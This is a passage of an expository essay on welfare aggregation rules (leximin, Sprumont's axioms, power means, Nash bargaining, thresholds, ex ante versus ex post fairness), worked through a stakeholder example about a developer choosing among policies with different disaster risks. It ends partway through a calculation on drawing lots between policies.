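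d'Aspremont and Gevers call this "extremist" equity. Using an argument of Hammond's, they prove that leximin is the only rule that combines it with the strong Pareto principle, anonymity, and the requirement to rank any two options by people's utilities for those two alone. A condition about two people thus settles conflicts in groups of any size. Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, shows how this happens, and his reasoning works with three people.

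| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| L | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| M | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ben is indifferent between K and L, and Ann is worse off than Cal under both, so L is better. Cal is indifferent between L and M, and Ann is worse off than Ben under both, so M is better. M must then be better than K, although Ann gains only 0.02 and Ben and Cal lose 0.60 each. This holds even if L isn't available, because the ranking of K and M can't depend on it. Each additional person adds a step to the chain. In *Equity in Two Person Situations*, Hammond (1979) proved a general version of this result, that a standard of equity that governs every two-person conflict must govern all social choices.

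Sen finds the condition appealing for two people but doubts that it makes sense for one person's interests to prevail over those of a billion others. Even for two people, he thinks it is most persuasive when we can tell who is worse off but not how much each person would gain or lose. d'Aspremont and Gevers make that case precise by assuming that we can compare levels of utility but not gains, and that people who are indifferent among all the options have no influence. If we also assume strong Pareto, anonymity and independence, either the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict or the better-off person does. Rejecting a rule that always favours the better off then leaves only leximin.

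This argument is strong when its premise holds, but range normalisation makes the premise hard to maintain, because the gambles behind the 0-to-1 scores also measure how large one step is compared with another. If we trust the scale enough to say that the tenth stakeholder's 0.30 is lower than a cautious person's 0.99, it seems arbitrary to ignore that one loss on the same scale is sixty times as large as another. Tungodden (1999), in *Hammond Equity*, helps leximin's defenders somewhat by deriving the rule from a much weaker condition on two-person conflicts, which does not in effect limit us to comparing levels.

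In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), Hammond welcomed axioms that narrow the options to leximin and utilitarianism, but said that choosing between them seems to require "deeper principles". By then he had come to favour utilitarianism. He agreed with Harsanyi that people who don't know their place in society should maximise expected utility, though he wanted a different concept of utility.

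### Sprumont's theorem

The results so far assume that we can compare people's utilities. Sprumont starts with only people's preferences over lotteries, so his axioms have to determine both the scale for comparing utilities and the rule for combining them. He was responding to Diamond's complaint about coin tosses, which also applies to relative utilitarianism. When two people want opposite things, relative utilitarianism ranks a fair coin toss no higher than giving one of them their way.

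He lists five axioms and proves that relative leximin is the only rule that satisfies them all. For each axiom, he also gives a rule that violates only that axiom.

| Axiom | What it demands | A rule that violates only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Principle | If everyone finds a at least as good as b, so does the collective. If someone also strictly prefers a, the collective does too. | Indifference between all options |
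| Anonymity | Exchanging preferences among people changes nothing. | Follow the first person's score, then the second's to break ties, and so on |
| Preference for Compromise | Suppose some people prefer a to b and everyone else prefers b to a. If each person strictly prefers c to whichever of the two they like less, and likes c no more than the other, then c is at least as good as a or at least as good as b. | Relative utilitarianism |
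| Independence of Inessential Expansions | Adding alternatives that nobody finds better than their current best or worse than their current worst does not change the ranking of the old ones. | Leximin on certain other scales |
| Separability | The ranking of a and b does not depend on the preferences of people who are indifferent between them. | Relative maximin, with ties broken by the sum |

Independence of Inessential Expansions leads to the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose two separate decisions offer people options with the same 0-to-1 scores. We can merge the two menus, treating each person's best outcomes in both as equally good and their worst outcomes as equally bad. This doesn't change anyone's range, so by the axiom the original rankings still hold. By the Pareto Principle, the collective must be indifferent between options with identical scores, so its ranking of options can depend only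 on their scores. The ranking could still vary with which people are indifferent to everything, but Separability rules that out.

The other four axioms then produce leximin. Suppose that a gives two people scores of 0.2 and 1, b gives them 1 and 0.2, and c gives both 0.3. By Anonymity, a and b are equally good. The two people disagree about a and b, but both prefer c to the one they like less, so c is a compromise and must be at least as good as a. By the same reasoning, c would still be at least as good as a if the 0.2s were raised to 0.25. By the Pareto Principle, a with 0.25 is strictly better than a with 0.2, so c is strictly better than the original a. This ranking favors the higher lowest score, even though c's total is 0.6 and a's is 1.2.

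For larger groups, Sprumont compares an option with every rearrangement of another option's scores and again finds that the option with the higher minimum score ranks higher. Separability extends this result from maximin to leximin. If the lowest scores under two options are equal, separability lets us raise both to 1 without changing the ranking, and then compare the lowest scores that remain. In groups of three or more, only this extension needs separability, since Sprumont reports that the other four axioms already imply relative maximin.

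Relative utilitarianism satisfies every axiom except Preference for Compromise, so the case for leximin over the sum rule depends on that axiom. The axiom is much stronger than it sounds. In the two-person example, c would still beat a if c gave each person a utility of only 0.201. Sprumont admits that such a compromise may be "very poor", because switching to it can help its supporters far less than it hurts its opponents. Sprumont also admits that the axiom favours even the poorest compromises.

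The complaint about coin tosses does not justify choosing a compromise that gives each person 0.201. A toss between a and b gives each person an expected score of 0.6, so someone who values the toss has a reason to accept 0.6 each, but not 0.201 each. A rule that multiplied the two scores would rank the toss first (0.36), then a and b (0.2), and the compromise last (0.04). Anyone who objects to the compromise can reject the axiom and still dislike inequality.

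The axiom that produces the scale, Independence of Inessential Expansions, has a weaker defence. Sprumont defends it mainly as a practical convenience, and calls its restriction to unchanged best and worst outcomes "somewhat ad hoc". Without the axiom, leximin could use other scales. One of his examples scores an option by the share of all acceptable lotteries that a person finds no better than it. If the tenth stakeholder's utility for slow progress were 0.6 instead of 0.3, leximin would still pick Fast on the 0-to-1 scale, where Fast's lowest score is 0.90 and Staged's is about 0.75. On Sprumont's alternative scale, the lowest scores are about 0.82 for Fast and 0.84 for Staged, so leximin would pick Staged. The theorem therefore gives little moral reason to prefer the scale that leads to Fast.

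Sprumont also tried replacing this axiom with the weaker condition that Dhillon and Mertens used, under which adding redundant alternatives changes nothing. Other rules then satisfy all five conditions when there are two people, but he left open whether any do when there are three or more.

### Small gains and large losses

Leximin favours even a very small benefit to a worse-off person over very large benefits to others, as Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne note in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Most people would find this hard to accept if a barely noticeable gain to one person meant that a thousand others lost half of what they had. But it is surprisingly difficult to avoid if we think tiny gains to the well off can never justify a much larger loss to the worst off. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*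 (2010) proves that anyone who holds this view and accepts replication invariance must also accept maximin. Replication invariance requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when we copy the whole population several times.

Suppose that one person scores 0.1 and a thousand others score 0.9. Now suppose there are 5,000 copies of this society, and the 5,000 badly off people are helped one at a time. At each step, one of them gains 0.01 and every well-off person loses 0.0001. Someone who thinks that many tiny losses to the well-off can't add up to outweigh a larger gain to one of the worst off should approve every step, because the badly off person gains a hundred times as much as any other person loses. After 5,000 steps, each badly off person has gained 0.01 and each well-off person has lost 0.5. If copying a society makes no difference to which trades are acceptable, the same trade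 must be acceptable in the original society, where a thousand people each lose 0.5 so that one can gain 0.01.

This is probably the best reply to the charge that leximin is too extreme. The sum rule avoids the dilemma by letting tiny gains add up, and anyone who rejects both rules must give up replication invariance or something equally plausible. The reply shows that the alternatives have drawbacks too, but it doesn't make the trade itself easier to accept. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire study in which most participants rejected absolute priority for the worst off and also refused to sacrifice the worst off for small gains to many.

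Leximin can also reverse its ranking after an arbitrarily small change in scores. Suppose two people score 0.3 and 0.9 under X, and 0.3 and 0.4 under Y. Leximin ranks X above Y. If the first person's score under X drops to 0.2999, leximin ranks Y above X, and the second person's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Maximin ranks X and Y equally when their lowest scores are equal. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos count continuity among the properties that maximin shares with the sum rule, so leximin's jump comes from how it breaks such ties.

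In practice, maximin is hardly safer, because it too picks Y after the drop. An interviewer who changes the odds of a gamble by five percentage points at a time can't detect a difference of 0.0001, so measurement error may decide the choice. A developer could treat scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as ties, but then 0.30 ties with 0.34 and 0.34 ties with 0.38, while 0.38 beats 0.30, and such a rule can produce cycles.

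### Who counts as worst off?

The moral case for leximin is about people who are poor, ill or in danger, but relative leximin gives priority to whoever is furthest from their own best outcome, even if that person is none of these. The tenth stakeholder, whose utility for slow progress is 0.3, could be a patient who will die without a new treatment. A comfortable investor would have the same utility if they would accept a 70% chance of disaster for the possibility of an enormous fortune. Leximin chooses Fast in either case. A poor person who has learned to be content with little might score 0.95 under every policy and get no priority.

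Range normalisation also hides which stakeholder is most at risk. It scores a disaster 0 for everyone who ranks it last, even if the disaster would kill one stakeholder and only inconvenience the rest.

Sen has a related objection. He thinks leximin makes sense for settling conflicts between people's interests, but not for combining their judgements about what should be done. The nine cautious stakeholders may oppose Fast because they think nobody should gamble with other people's lives, rather than because they fear for themselves. In that case, a low score measures how strongly someone disagrees with a policy, and it would be odd to give the most disappointed person's opinion priority.

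Sprumont's restriction to acceptable alternatives keeps outrageous wishes out of the reference set, but the investor's wish for great gain is acceptable, so the score of 0.3 would remain. The restriction is also awkward for risky policies. The acceptable options are lotteries over acceptable outcomes, so if disaster is unacceptable, any policy with a chance of disaster is too, and only Hold is left. Almost any real policy carries a tiny risk of disaster, so a developer who followed the restriction strictly might have nothing to choose from.

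A more promising reply is to replace preferences with a measure of welfare or need. Leximin could then give priority to the patient and ignore the investor, which is much closer to what Rawls intended. But someone has to choose the measure. Hammond told Mongin that a few euros matter less when a rich person spends them on better wine than when a poor mother spends them on medicine for a desperately sick child, and he acknowledged that this comparison has significant ethical content. Few people would disagree about that case, but comparing a patient's need for a cure with other people's need for safety is much harder. A rule based on needs can also violate the Pareto principle. If the measure were health alone, leximin might choose a policy that everyone opposes, including the sick person it prioritizes.

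Defenders of leximin can also apply it to groups instead of individuals. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* states Rawls's principle in terms of the least advantaged group, so a single person with unusual preferences would not control the outcome. Suppose each group's score is its members' average utility on the outcome scale. If the tenth stakeholder is grouped with four cautious people, the group scores 0.852 for Hold, 0.894 for Staged and 0.90 for Fast, and leximin still picks Fast. With five cautious people, the scores are 0.875, 0.908 and 0.90, and leximin picks Staged.

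Averaging applies the sum rule within each group and leximin between groups. Small gains can therefore outweigh a large loss when the people affected are in the same group, and whoever defines the groups has considerable power. Grouping people by a shared need, such as an illness, would be easier to defend than grouping them by convenience. A group of patients like the tenth stakeholder would still get Fast, however many cautious people opposed it.

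## Are there rules between the two?

Most rules between the sum rule and leximin give extra weight to low scores, but enough small gains to better-off people can still outweigh a large loss to someone with a low score.

### Power means

The best-known rules of this kind are the power means. With the formula that Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) use in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, the score of policy x is

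Mₚ(x) = [(u₁(x)ᵖ + u₂(x)ᵖ + … + uₙ(x)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p),

where p is at most 1 and all utilities are positive. When p = 1, this is the average utility, so it ranks policies as the sum rule does. The formula has no value at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the score approaches the nth root of u₁(x) × u₂(x) × … × uₙ(x). Ranking policies by that product is known as the Nash product rule. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest utility, which is what maximin maximises.

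For any two options, a low enough finite p gives the same ranking as leximin, including how it breaks ties. Ann, Ben and Cal had sorted utilities of 4, 4 and 9 under Q and 4, 5 and 6 under R. Q has the higher mean at p = −1 (4.91 to 4.86), but R has the higher mean at p = −2, which matches leximin's ranking.

The next table applies the family to the ten stakeholders, with utilities scaled over outcomes. The last column shows how many cautious people would be needed, alongside one person like the tenth, for Hold to come first.

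| p | Hold | Staged | Fast | Cautious people needed for Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 0.921 | **0.934** | 0.900 | 18 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 0.879 | **0.924** | 0.900 | 41 |
| −1 | 0.805 | **0.911** | 0.900 | 98 |
| −2 | 0.702 | 0.894 | **0.900** | 243 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 0.300 | 0.574 | **0.900** | No number is enough |

Staged ranks first until p falls to about −1.66, and Fast ranks first below that. The parameter p sets how much more a small gain counts when it goes to someone badly off. Under Hold, the tenth stakeholder has 0.30 and each cautious one has 0.99, so a small gain to the tenth counts 3.3 times as much as the same gain to a cautious one at p = 0, about 11 times as much at p = −1 and about 36 times at p = −2. Which ratio is right is an ethical question, and here the choice between 11 and 36 determines whether everyone faces a 2% or a 10% chance of disaster.

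*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists conditions that lead to this family. If a ranking is continuous, treats people alike, rises with their utilities and does not depend on anyone whose utility stays the same, it must be based on the sum of some function of each person's utility. If doubling everyone's utilities must leave the ranking unchanged, that function has to be a power or a logarithm. The Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, then excludes p above 1, but none of these conditions narrows p further. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that applies the Nash product, or any other power mean with a finite p below 1, to people's expected utilities will violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions in some choices.

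### The Nash product and its zero point

One advantage of the Nash product over the other power means is that its ranking of policies doesn't depend on the units in which each stakeholder's utility is measured. If we multiply the tenth stakeholder's utilities by 20, every policy's product becomes 20 times as large and the ranking stays the same. Only proportional changes in utility affect the ranking. Moving from Hold to Staged raises the tenth stakeholder's utility by 91% and lowers each of the nine cautious stakeholders' utilities by 1.6%. The nine losses alone would reduce the product by 13%, but with the tenth stakeholder's gain it rises by 66%.

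But proportions depend on where we put zero. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, published in 1950, each person's zero is what they would get if the parties failed to agree. The parties consider only agreements that leave nobody worse off than that, and choose the one with the largest product of gains. The ten stakeholders could end up with any of the three policies, depending on this disagreement outcome. (Rush was the policy with equal chances of disaster and great gain.)

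| If nobody agrees, the result is | Policies that leave nobody worse off | Nash product picks |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Hold, Staged, Fast | Staged |
| Rush | Staged, Fast | Fast |
| Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Fast | Fast | Fast |

If the developer will keep things as they are until everyone agrees, the cautious nine get their favourite policy without conceding anything. More generally, people gain influence when their zero rises, because the same improvement is then a larger proportion of their gains. If the tenth's zero rises from 0 to 0.3 while everyone else's stays at 0, Fast has the highest product. Hold has the highest product if the nine's zero rises to 0.85 instead. People who can manage well without an agreement therefore get more of what they want. This is a realistic prediction of how people bargain, but it is hard to defend as fair when their strong position comes from luck.

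*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares the Nash product with the sum. Moore, Choi and Levine argue that the need for a disagreement point is not a serious drawback, because assigning utilities to that point is much like assigning them to any other option. This is a fair answer to the worry that we can't measure the point, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether the relevant alternative is delay, a rival's riskier system or something else.

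In *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026), which studies the division of goods, a division that leaves anyone with nothing has zero welfare when p is negative. The same is true of the Nash product. If we scale the ten stakeholders' utilities over policies, Hold and Fast each give someone 0, so Staged comes first for every p at or below 0, however many cautious people there are. Under this scaling, each person can veto a policy by ranking it last, and if every policy is somebody's least favourite, all the policies tie at zero.

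### Combining the sum with a minimum

Other rules use the sum and the lowest score separately. A theorem that Deschamps and Gevers published in 1978 shows why such rules always have a drawback. Suppose we can compare people's utility levels as well as their gains, but no level has a special meaning, so the ranking must stay the same when everyone's zero and unit change in the same way. As Sakamoto (2024) restates the theorem in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, a rule that also respects the Pareto principle, anonymity and separability must be leximin, leximax (which gives absolute priority to the best off), or a rule that follows the sum whenever two totals differ. Any rule in between has to treat some level as special, as the power means treat zero, or give up one of the other conditions.

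Maximin with ties broken by the sum violates separability, as Sprumont noted, so someone with no stake in the decision can change it. For the ten stakeholders, the rule picks Fast, which has the highest minimum. Suppose an eleventh person joins who is indifferent to everything and scores 0 throughout, as in Peitler and Schlag's convention. All three policies then have a minimum of 0, so the sum breaks the tie and the rule picks Staged.

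A weighted average of the mean and the minimum has the same weakness. For the original ten, it switches from Staged to Fast once the minimum gets more than about 9.5% of the weight. Bossert and Kamaga (2018) derive this kind of rule from axioms in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*. Some other combinations can violate the Pigou–Dalton principle, so a transfer to a worse-off person may lower the policy's score. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) examines one such family.

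Another approach is to maximise the sum subject to a floor, a minimum that every person must get. A floor of 0.4 rules out Hold, which gives the tenth person only 0.30, so Staged is chosen because it has a higher sum than Fast. Staged would still be chosen with a million cautious people, whereas the plain sum rule switches to Hold once there are eighteen. A floor therefore answers the objection that small gains can add up to outweigh one person's large loss, without letting that person dictate the choice.

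A floor makes the choice discontinuous. Staged gives the tenth person 0.574, so it satisfies a floor of 0.57 but not one of 0.58, and the choice jumps to Fast. With a floor above 0.90, no policy qualifies. *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy* (Nakada and Sakamoto, 2024) studies rules that deal with such cases by first comparing how far people fall below a threshold in total, and considering everyone above it only to break ties. In the simplest version, a threshold of 0.95 gives total shortfalls of 0.65 for Hold, 0.376 for Staged and 0.50 for Fast, so Staged comes first. But even the smallest reduction in the total shortfall outweighs any loss to people who remain above the threshold.

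Nakada and Sakamoto also consider rules with several thresholds, where people below each threshold have priority over people above it. With no thresholds, their family contains the sum rule and other rules that add up some function of each person's utility. With a threshold between any two utility levels, it becomes leximin, which therefore has the same kind of jump as a floor, but at every level.

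A floor makes most sense where some level of utility is special. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, cites Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of utility "below which misery dominates". The 0-to-1 scale doesn't identify such a level, but Fleurbaey and Zuber's poverty line comes closer.

### Which rule do people find intuitive?

Moore and colleagues asked 408 people in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by different amounts.

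| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 102. One group saw only the numbers, one saw a chart that showed totals as areas, one saw a chart that showed products as volumes, and one saw both charts. Language models answered the same questions, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. The table gives the results for scenarios in which every outcome was 1, 51 or 101.

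| | People, numbers only | People, with charts | GPT-4, numbers only | GPT-4, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: chose the product's option | 116 of 216 | 145 to 165 of 216 | 63 of 72 | 60 to 67 of 72 |
| Rules disagree: chose the sum's option | 37 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Rules agree: chose the shared option | 56 of 132 | 85 to 100 of 132 | 16 of 40 | 18 to 26 of 40 |

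People clearly preferred the product's option, even with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum. But these scenarios cannot distinguish the Nash product from leximin, because the two rules rank every possible proposal in the same order when three groups can each get only 1, 51 or 101. Moore and colleagues report that participants also preferred the product to maximin, but only their other scenarios, where outcomes could fall anywhere between 1 and 101, can separate the product from leximin. They also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants favoured the product wherever these two rules differed, but the rules never differed when the penalty weight was 0.2 or 0.3, so a mildly egalitarian sum explains the answers equally well.

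The wording may have mattered too, since "compromise" suggests a balanced result. The choice of zero point may also have mattered. If we add $50 to every saving in the example, proposal two has the larger product as well as the larger sum, and we don't know whether participants would have followed the product there. The sample was also selective, since only 646 of 3,239 people passed a test on reading the charts. The results are good evidence that people reject the plain sum when it leaves a group with almost nothing, but much weaker evidence for multiplication.

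GPT-4 often missed the option that both rules favoured, and Moore and colleagues conclude from this that the models' judgments differ in important ways from people's. But when both had only numbers, GPT-4 chose that option 40% of the time and people 42%. The gap appears when people have charts and the model has descriptions. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, because GPT-4 could do the calculations when the researchers asked for the largest area or volume. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently.

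### Offering a small set of policies

If people can't agree on p, developers can calculate which policies are best at different values of p and let people choose among those. Kim and colleagues call a set of policies an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible score. For the ten stakeholders, Staged and Fast form a perfect portfolio (α = 1), because one or the other scores highest at every p.

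The algorithm starts with the best policy for a very low p and raises p as long as it can guarantee that this policy scores at least α times the best score. It then finds the best policy for the new p and repeats. It doesn't have to check every value of p, because a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at p = −2 is at least 95% of the best score at p = 0, the policy also scores at least 95% of the best at every p in between.

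The number of policies this requires grows with ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It does not depend on the number of stakeholders. The guarantee holds only if every reward is positive, so it would not cover the ten stakeholders' utilities when we scale them over policies.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi service, on aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers and can telephone only some of them each week. In the ARMMAN problem, one policy achieved at least 92% of the best score for every p they checked, and a portfolio of two achieved 98%. Two policies picked at random averaged 55%. In all three tests, ten policies or fewer were enough to get close to 100%. The researchers also charted how three ARMMAN policies would affect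 women of different ages and levels of education, which is probably more useful to the organisation's staff than a value of p.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh say that this work lets decision-makers weigh trade-offs without first committing to one definition of social welfare. They are also studying how to learn the rule from past decisions, though a rule learned this way would carry over any unfairness in those decisions.

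A high α does not guarantee a good range of choices. Fast scores 0.90 at every p and no policy scores above 0.934, so Fast always achieves at least 96% of the best score. If we set α at 0.95, Kim and colleagues' algorithm would return only Fast, the policy that nine of the ten people rank last. Even the perfect portfolio would omit Hold, because no power mean ranks it first on this scale. The number of options needed also depends on the family of rules. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) gives a case in which two options are enough for every rule in one family, while a portfolio for another family must grow with the number of objectives.

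## Should fairness be judged before or after the risk is resolved?

So far, we have applied leximin and the power means to people's expected utilities, which describe their prospects before anyone knows how a policy will turn out. This is the ex ante approach. The ex post approach applies them to the utilities people end up with. Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Ben a utility of 1 and the other 0, while a safe option gives each of them 0.4.

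| | Coin toss | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities (ex ante) | **1** | 0.8 |
| Expected value of the sum (ex post) | **1** | 0.8 |
| Lowest expected utility (ex ante) | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| Expected value of the lowest utility (ex post) | 0 | **0.4** |

The sum rule picks the toss both ex ante and ex post, because adding over people and averaging over outcomes give the same result in either order. Leximin picks the toss ex ante and the safe option ex post. Averaging first gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each, even though one of them is certain to get 0.

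This agreement is special to the sum. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition. Roughly, the condition requires that choosing before the uncertainty is resolved gives the same expected result as choosing afterwards.

The Pareto principle also has an ex ante and an ex post version, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain. Ann and Ben both prefer the toss beforehand, so the ex ante version requires choosing it. The ex post version does not, because whoever loses would rather have had 0.4. Anyone who applies leximin ex post must therefore reject the ex ante Pareto principle, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

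For the ten stakeholders on the outcome scale, leximin picks Fast under either approach. The tenth stakeholder's utility is never higher than anyone else's, so the expected lowest utility equals the tenth's expected utility.

### Diamond's coin toss

The best-known argument for judging fairness ex ante comes from Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. It concerns cases where two people have an equal claim to something only one can have. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Under the sum rule, giving the kidney to one patient outright is as good as tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought a toss was better because it gives both people a "fair shake".

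His objection conflicts with State Dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however the world turns out. One patient gets the kidney whichever way the coin lands, so by this principle the toss is no better than giving it to one of them outright. Leximin applied ex post is also indifferent, because someone always ends up with 0, so only ex ante leximin prefers the toss.

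The philosopher John Broome replied that we should describe the outcomes more fully, because losing a fair toss is not the same as being passed over. If being passed over gives a patient a utility of −0.1 instead of 0, the outright gift totals 0.9 and the toss totals 1, so the toss ranks higher even under the sum rule. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but point out that this alone does not tell us how to redescribe them, or whether we can do so without contradiction. They also consider whether a 50% chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of getting one. If it is worth 0.55 to each patient, the toss totals 1.1. But the patients' preferences then violate expected utility theory, on which all the scores for the ten stakeholders depend.

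Broome also thought that a lottery gives people's claims some "surrogate satisfaction", which can outweigh a loss of fairness in the outcome. Lazenby (2014) argues that fairness in the outcome should always come first. On that view, a toss is still the fairest way to allocate the kidney, but Ann and Ben's toss is less fair than giving each of them 0.4.

*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) challenges the intuition that tossing a coin for a prize is fairer than giving it to Ann outright. Suppose a device selects the winner and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial judge does not care whether the name is Ann's or Ben's, so covering it up should make no difference. A coin tossed in a particular way is also such a device, since the toss already determines who will win, even though we can't read the name. Tossing the coin is then no better than giving Ann the prize,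 unless someone chose her for a bad reason, such as her being the niece of the king's butler.

That exception gives Diamond's supporters much of what they want. A lottery protects people from favouritism, and those who run a selection process can't always prove they were impartial. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) cite the trial of a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because there was no other way to guard against partiality.

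However, a further example, which Fleurbaey takes from Broome and others, counts against judging only ex ante.

| | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them wins | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intuitively, each row is better than the one above it. The sum rule ranks all three equally, ex ante leximin ranks the last two equally, and ex post leximin ranks the first two equally. Averaging the last two columns gives 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which matches the intuitive ranking. Some economists have proposed mixed rules like this, but Fleurbaey later objected that such rules combine the drawbacks of both approaches.

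### Fleurbaey's criterion

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) describes a serious drawback of each of the three main approaches. The sum rule has the familiar drawback of ignoring how utility is distributed.

Under ex ante equality, a policy can be acceptable even though every possible result counts as worse. Leximin on expected utilities ranks Ann and Ben's toss above the safe option, but ranks both results of the toss below it. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will help either the far north and south or the tropics, at the other's expense. If everyone's chances of gaining and losing balance out, the change counts as harmless under ex ante equality, although either result will count as much worse.

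A rule that favors ex post equality can reject the option everyone prefers, even when no option would create inequality. Suppose a rule maximizes the expected sum of the square roots of people's final utilities, which gives extra weight to people with low utility. The options are a coin toss that gives Ann and Ben either 1 each or 0 each, and a certain 0.4 each. The toss has an expected total of 1 and the certain option has a total of 2 × √0.4 ≈ 1.26, so the rule selects the certain option. But Ann and Ben both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, and they end up equal either way. Taking square roots to reduce inequality also makes the rule more averse to risk than Ann and Ben are.

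Fleurbaey's solution is to replace each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it. The value of a policy is the expected value of these equivalents:

W = Σₛ πₛ × φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁ₛ) + φ(u₂ₛ) + … + φ(uₙₛ)) / n],

where πₛ is the probability of outcome s and uᵢₛ is person i's utility in it. The function φ gives extra weight to low utilities, and φ⁻¹ converts the average back into a utility.

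If φ is the square root, φ⁻¹ is the square. When one person gets 1 and the other 0, the average of the square roots is 0.5, and squaring it gives an equivalent of 0.25. So the toss that only one person can win is worth 0.25, less than the safe option's 0.4. The toss that both win or both lose is worth 0.5, so the rule now agrees with Ann and Ben. If φ(u) is uᵖ for some p between 0 and 1, each equivalent is the power mean of the utilities in that outcome. The expected lowest utility is also a rule of this kind, with the lowest utility as the equivalent.

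Fleurbaey derives the family from three conditions. If every possible outcome of one policy is better than the corresponding outcome of another, the first policy is better. If people are certain to end up equal, the rule must follow their unanimous preference between risks. If there is no risk, it must follow their unanimous preference between outcomes. The first and third conditions let us replace each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility. People then always end up equal, so by the second condition we rank policies by expected utility.

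To extend the criterion to leximin, we sort the utilities in each outcome from lowest to highest, take the expected utility at each rank, and apply leximin to the resulting list. Fleurbaey proves that this is the only rule that satisfies a dominance condition, anonymity, a version of Hammond's equity condition, and the strong Pareto principle restricted to risks that never change who is better off than whom. Ex ante leximin satisfies all of these except dominance.

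*Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) compares axioms for Fleurbaey's family of ex post rules with axioms for a family of ex ante rules. With at least three people and some conditions on the variety of their preferences, only utilitarian rules satisfy both sets. Anyone who wants to reduce inequality therefore has to choose between the ex ante and ex post requirements.

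The main drawback of Fleurbaey's criterion is that we can no longer evaluate a risk by looking only at the people it affects. Suppose Ben will have a utility of 0.5 whatever happens, while Ann can have either 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. She prefers the gamble, and Ben is unaffected. But the expected lowest utility is 0.25 with the gamble and 0.4 without it, so the gamble is worse under ex post leximin. If Ben had 0 or 1 instead of 0.5, the gamble would be better.

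Fleurbaey points out that the people who really face no risk are the dead. Counting them lets their past utilities help determine which risks the living may take, but leaving them out makes the evaluation depend on when we make it. He also proves that a rule must essentially be a weighted sum if it satisfies dominance and lets a group take a shared risk whenever all its members want to and everyone outside the group is unaffected and faces no risk. He calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general.

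He replies that it is reasonable to worry about a gamble that might leave future generations worse off than their ancestors, and compares this concern to sustainability. That makes some sense for generations, but it is much harder to see why Ben's moderate comfort should prevent Ann from risking her own utility.

### Drawing lots between policies

If fairness depends on people's prospects, a developer can sometimes improve them by drawing lots between policies. The sum rule never benefits from this, because the total for a draw is an average of the policies' totals and can't exceed the highest one. Leximin can benefit. With utilities scaled over policies, Staged gives each cautious stakeholder 0.824 and the tenth 0.457, while Fast gives them 0 and 1. If the developer chooses Fast with probability q and Staged otherwise, the scores are

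- 0.824 × (1 − q) for each cautious stakeholder
- 0.457 + 0.543 × q for the tenth.

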